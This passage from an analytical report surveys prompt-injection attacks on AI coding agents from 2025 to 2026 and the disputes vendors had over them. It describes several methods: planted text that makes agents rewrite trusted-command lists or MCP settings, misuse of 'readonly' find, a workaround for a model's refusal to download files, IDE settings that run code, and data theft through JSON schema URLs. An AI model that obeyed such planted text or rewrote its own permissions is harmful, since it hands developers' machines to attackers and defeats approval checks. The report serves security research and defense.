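When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information, he pointed out that the agent could also write VS Code's task file or add MCP servers. He published this in August 2025, six months before Cymulate reported the task-file attack on Kiro, so AWS had public notice that the task file was dangerous. Rehberger also noted that developers often use several agents on the same project, and warned that one agent could rewrite another's configuration files. A vendor that protects only its own product's files doesn't prevent this.

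Sourcegraph's Amp kept its list of trusted commands and its MCP servers in the user's VS Code settings, outside the project. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* says this is usually a good approach, because most agents can write only inside the project folder. But Amp's agent could write outside it without approval. Planted text could make the agent add commands to the trusted list or add an MCP server, which Amp started immediately. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within a few days of Rehberger's report. He doesn't explain how the fix works or mention a CVE.

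Amazon Q Developer, AWS's older coding assistant, was vulnerable because AWS misjudged what one command could do. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, its VS Code extension sorted terminal commands into categories and ran the "readonly" ones without asking the user. These included `find`, which searches for files but can also run other programs, so planted text could make the agent use it to run anything. The attack didn't require changing any settings, so protecting the settings files would not have stopped it.

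Rehberger found that the model, Claude 4, often refused to download files from a remote server, even when he disguised the command, so he needed a more elaborate workaround to make it download and run a remote program. The model's training made that version of the attack harder, but it didn't stop the agent from opening the calculator.

AWS released a fix on 17 July, 13 days after Rehberger's report. Judging by the code, the fix moved `find` into a category that requires approval. AWS asked Rehberger to delay publication for four weeks so it could assign a CVE, then decided against one because the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger didn't understand what AWS meant by this. AWS may have been making the same argument as in its later bulletin on Kiro, which referred to "local system access".

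| Product | Safeguard that failed | Fix | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Approval for commands, after the agent changed the trusted list or added an MCP server | Approval in Supervised mode, August 2025 | None |
| GitHub Copilot | All approval prompts, after the agent changed a workspace setting | Security update, August 2025 | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Amp | Approval for commands, after the agent changed the user's settings | Update within days, July 2025 | None mentioned |
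| Amazon Q Developer | Approval for commands, because AWS had classed `find` as read-only | Approval for `find`, July 2025 | None |

### Old features that became dangerous

Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in a six-month investigation, which he published in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. His attacks made agents misuse ordinary features of the underlying editor, whereas Rehberger's attacks on Kiro, Copilot and Amp mostly changed settings that controlled the agent. Marzouk told The Hacker News that vendors treat these editor features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years".

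One of his examples uses a setting that gives the location of the program that checks PHP code. Developers need the setting because they install PHP in different places, and there was little reason to worry about it when only they could change it. But planted text can make an agent put an attacker's code into an executable file in the project and then point the setting at it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*, the editor runs the code as soon as someone opens or creates a PHP file.

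Another example steals data without running any command. A file in JSON, a common data format, can include the web address of a schema, which describes what the file should contain, and the editor fetches the schema automatically. An attacker can therefore have the agent read a secret and write a JSON file whose schema address points to the attacker's server and contains the secret. The editor sends the secret to that server when it requests the schema. VS Code, JetBrains' editors and Zed all made such requests. Showing the developer a preview of the change didn't prevent them. Protecting a list of sensitive files, as Kiro does, wouldn't reliably help either, because an attacker can use an ordinary JSON file.

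The attacks that ran code through settings files depended on the agent writing files without approval. The Hacker News notes that this was the default for files inside the workspace. The task-file attack on Kiro worked the same way two months later.

Marzouk reported that every product he tested was vulnerable. Tom's Hardware names ten, including Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Neither news report explains how he chose them, but they are well-known products, not a random sample. The result is good evidence that the problem wasn't limited to one or two careless vendors. It doesn't mean that every attack worked on every product, or show how often an attack would succeed. The products also aren't independent. Cursor and Kiro, for example, are both based on VS Code, so a risky VS Code feature can make both vulnerable.

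The count of 24 CVEs is also hard to interpret. Marzouk's settings attack on Copilot shares a CVE number with Rehberger's, although the two attacks changed different settings. The schema attack received CVEs for Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains' Junie but not for Copilot or Kiro. Anthropic addressed it by adding a security warning to Claude Code.

According to Tom's Hardware, Marzouk concluded that vendors can't eliminate this kind of flaw in the short term, because they would have to redesign how editors let agents read, write and act. They can still make the flaw much harder to exploit, for instance by requiring approval for more kinds of file.

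### How often the attacks work

The main measurements from 2025 are in *Your AI, My Shell*, which tested Copilot as well as Cursor. Its 314 attacks, hidden in files of coding rules, covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers use. On one TypeScript project, which the researchers asked the agents to refactor, the success rates ranged from 41.1% to 83.4%:

| Product | Model | Success rate |
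|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more resistant in Copilot than in Cursor, so the software around a model seems to matter a lot. The paper doesn't establish which part of the software caused the difference.

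The researchers had set both products to run commands without approval, so the rates measure how often the agents obeyed planted text, not how often an attacker could get past an approval prompt. The researchers ran each attack only once and counted it as a success even if the agent completed only part of it. But when they checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the successes were complete.

The planted text's wording mattered much more than the developer's request. In a smaller test of 20 attacks on Cursor, 15 succeeded when the text called the command a mandatory first step for debugging. None succeeded when the text still said the command was for debugging but no longer called it mandatory. When the researchers varied the developer's request instead, between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded for each request tested.

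The researchers also told Cursor to put the malicious commands in the project's main program instead of running them directly. It wrote code containing them in 277 of 314 tests. A developer who later ran the program would run the commands too, so taking away an agent's access to the terminal wouldn't be enough to stop the attack.

These rates come from 2025 versions of both products and are now mainly of historical interest. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (May 2026) includes no newer tests, but two later papers do.

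Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted malicious code in 20 real projects and gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, ordinary tasks in them. An attack succeeded if the code sent a particular file to the researchers' server. This happened in 45.5% of runs when the agent was asked to run the project's tests, 24.9% when asked to install the project, 14.8% when asked to add a feature and 8.6% when asked to fix a bug. Agents asked to run tests seem to run the test files rather than inspect them. The most resistant combination of agent and model was Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

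Giving Codex security rules made it warn the user more often but didn't clearly reduce the number of successful attacks, partly because the warning often came after the malicious code had run. Unlike the Kiro attack, the attacks in this experiment didn't require the agent to obey any text. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would also have run the malicious code.

*CARI* (2026) is closer to the Kiro attack because it injects instructions while the agent is working. Its attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The rates rose to 84.7% and 98.0% when the same models ran in a simpler agent called mini-swe-agent. Success also varied widely by type of attack. Attacks that collected the computer's IP address always succeeded, while attempts to add a fake key for remote access never succeeded against Codex or Claude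 Code. The attacks that failed most often were those that openly named sensitive commands or files, so the agents may have been reacting to the wording rather than the danger.

The rates from 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable, because the attacks, tasks and models all differ. The difference between 84% and 61%, for example, doesn't show that agents improved. But the newer tests show that some 2026 products remained easy to attack, at least when they ran without approval prompts.

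### Real attacks

Real attackers have tried planting text for coding agents on GitHub. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments posted there between August 2025 and September 2026. It looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives in full, and found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. It also searched the READMEs of two million popular projects and found attacks in four.

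Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorts new bug reports. These agents mostly run in automated workflows rather than on a developer's computer. The most common goal was to steal passwords or access tokens. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's agent to copy its GitHub access token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

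Nakibly and Babo don't list rewriting an agent's settings among the attackers' goals. The nearest case is a README with instructions for coding agents to download, install and run a long training process without asking the user to confirm. Some of the 43 attacks may have come from security researchers, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to check whether a test has worked.

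The census counts attempts and doesn't show whether any of the targeted agents obeyed. To estimate this, Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed the planted instructions in eight of them. The other four followed none, though Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 cases, which would also have stopped it from doing its job. They ran each attack only once per model. Still, the result suggests that the real attacks so far have been less effective than the ones researchers design, or that the newest models resist them better, or both.

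The true number of attempts is certainly higher, because the search left out visible text, source code and the instruction files that agents read. Attackers do use instruction files. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* cites a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 "skills", which are sets of instructions that people share for use with AI agents. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. These figures don't show how many developers were harmed.

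### Whose responsibility

In 2026, approval prompts themselves proved unreliable in several products, which made the disagreement between vendors public. In a flaw that the security company Wiz named GhostApproval, a malicious project contained a link disguised as an ordinary file. When an agent edited that file, it changed a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, and in several tools the approval prompt showed only the harmless name. Mascellino (2026) reports in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* that Amazon, Google and Cursor treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged Wiz's report but hadn't released fixes by July.

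Anthropic argued that Claude Code's behavior wasn't a vulnerability. It said that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision, which puts the attack "outside our threat model".

There is a reasonable argument for this. A project can contain build scripts and tests that run code on the developer's computer with or without an AI agent, as the experiment by Zhu and colleagues illustrates. Approval prompts for file edits therefore can't make a hostile project safe to work on, and a vendor that implied otherwise might encourage developers to be careless. Asking developers to decide once whether to trust a project is at least easy to understand.

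But people can consent only to what they know about. Someone who approves a change to one file hasn't agreed to a change to another, so Wiz argued that the misleading prompts bypassed informed consent. Trusting a project also doesn't mean trusting everything an agent will read while working on it, such as a web page. In Kiro's Autopilot mode, the developer hadn't approved the edit that gave the attacker control. The argument that the user chose to trust the project is therefore fairly strong for malicious code that the project would run anyway, but weak for an agent that changes its own permissions.

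Vendors haven't been consistent about what they treat as a vulnerability. Cursor fixed GhostApproval and issued a CVE, but in the same month it rejected a report from the security company Manifold about its command-line agent. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how a downloaded project could run a command before the agent asked whether the developer trusted it. This happened when the developer used a feature that gives the agent a separate copy of the project, and it didn't depend on the model following any instructions. Cursor moved the command behind the trust prompt within three days, then closed the report as having no security impact, partly because the user had to download or open an attacker's project first.

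Manifold replied that downloading projects is what the product is for. It also pointed out that Cursor had issued a CVE in 2025 for a similar flaw with the same requirement. Manifold has the better argument, since a trust prompt is meant to let people open a project before deciding whether to trust it. Cursor published no security advisory, so developers with older versions had no official warning to update.
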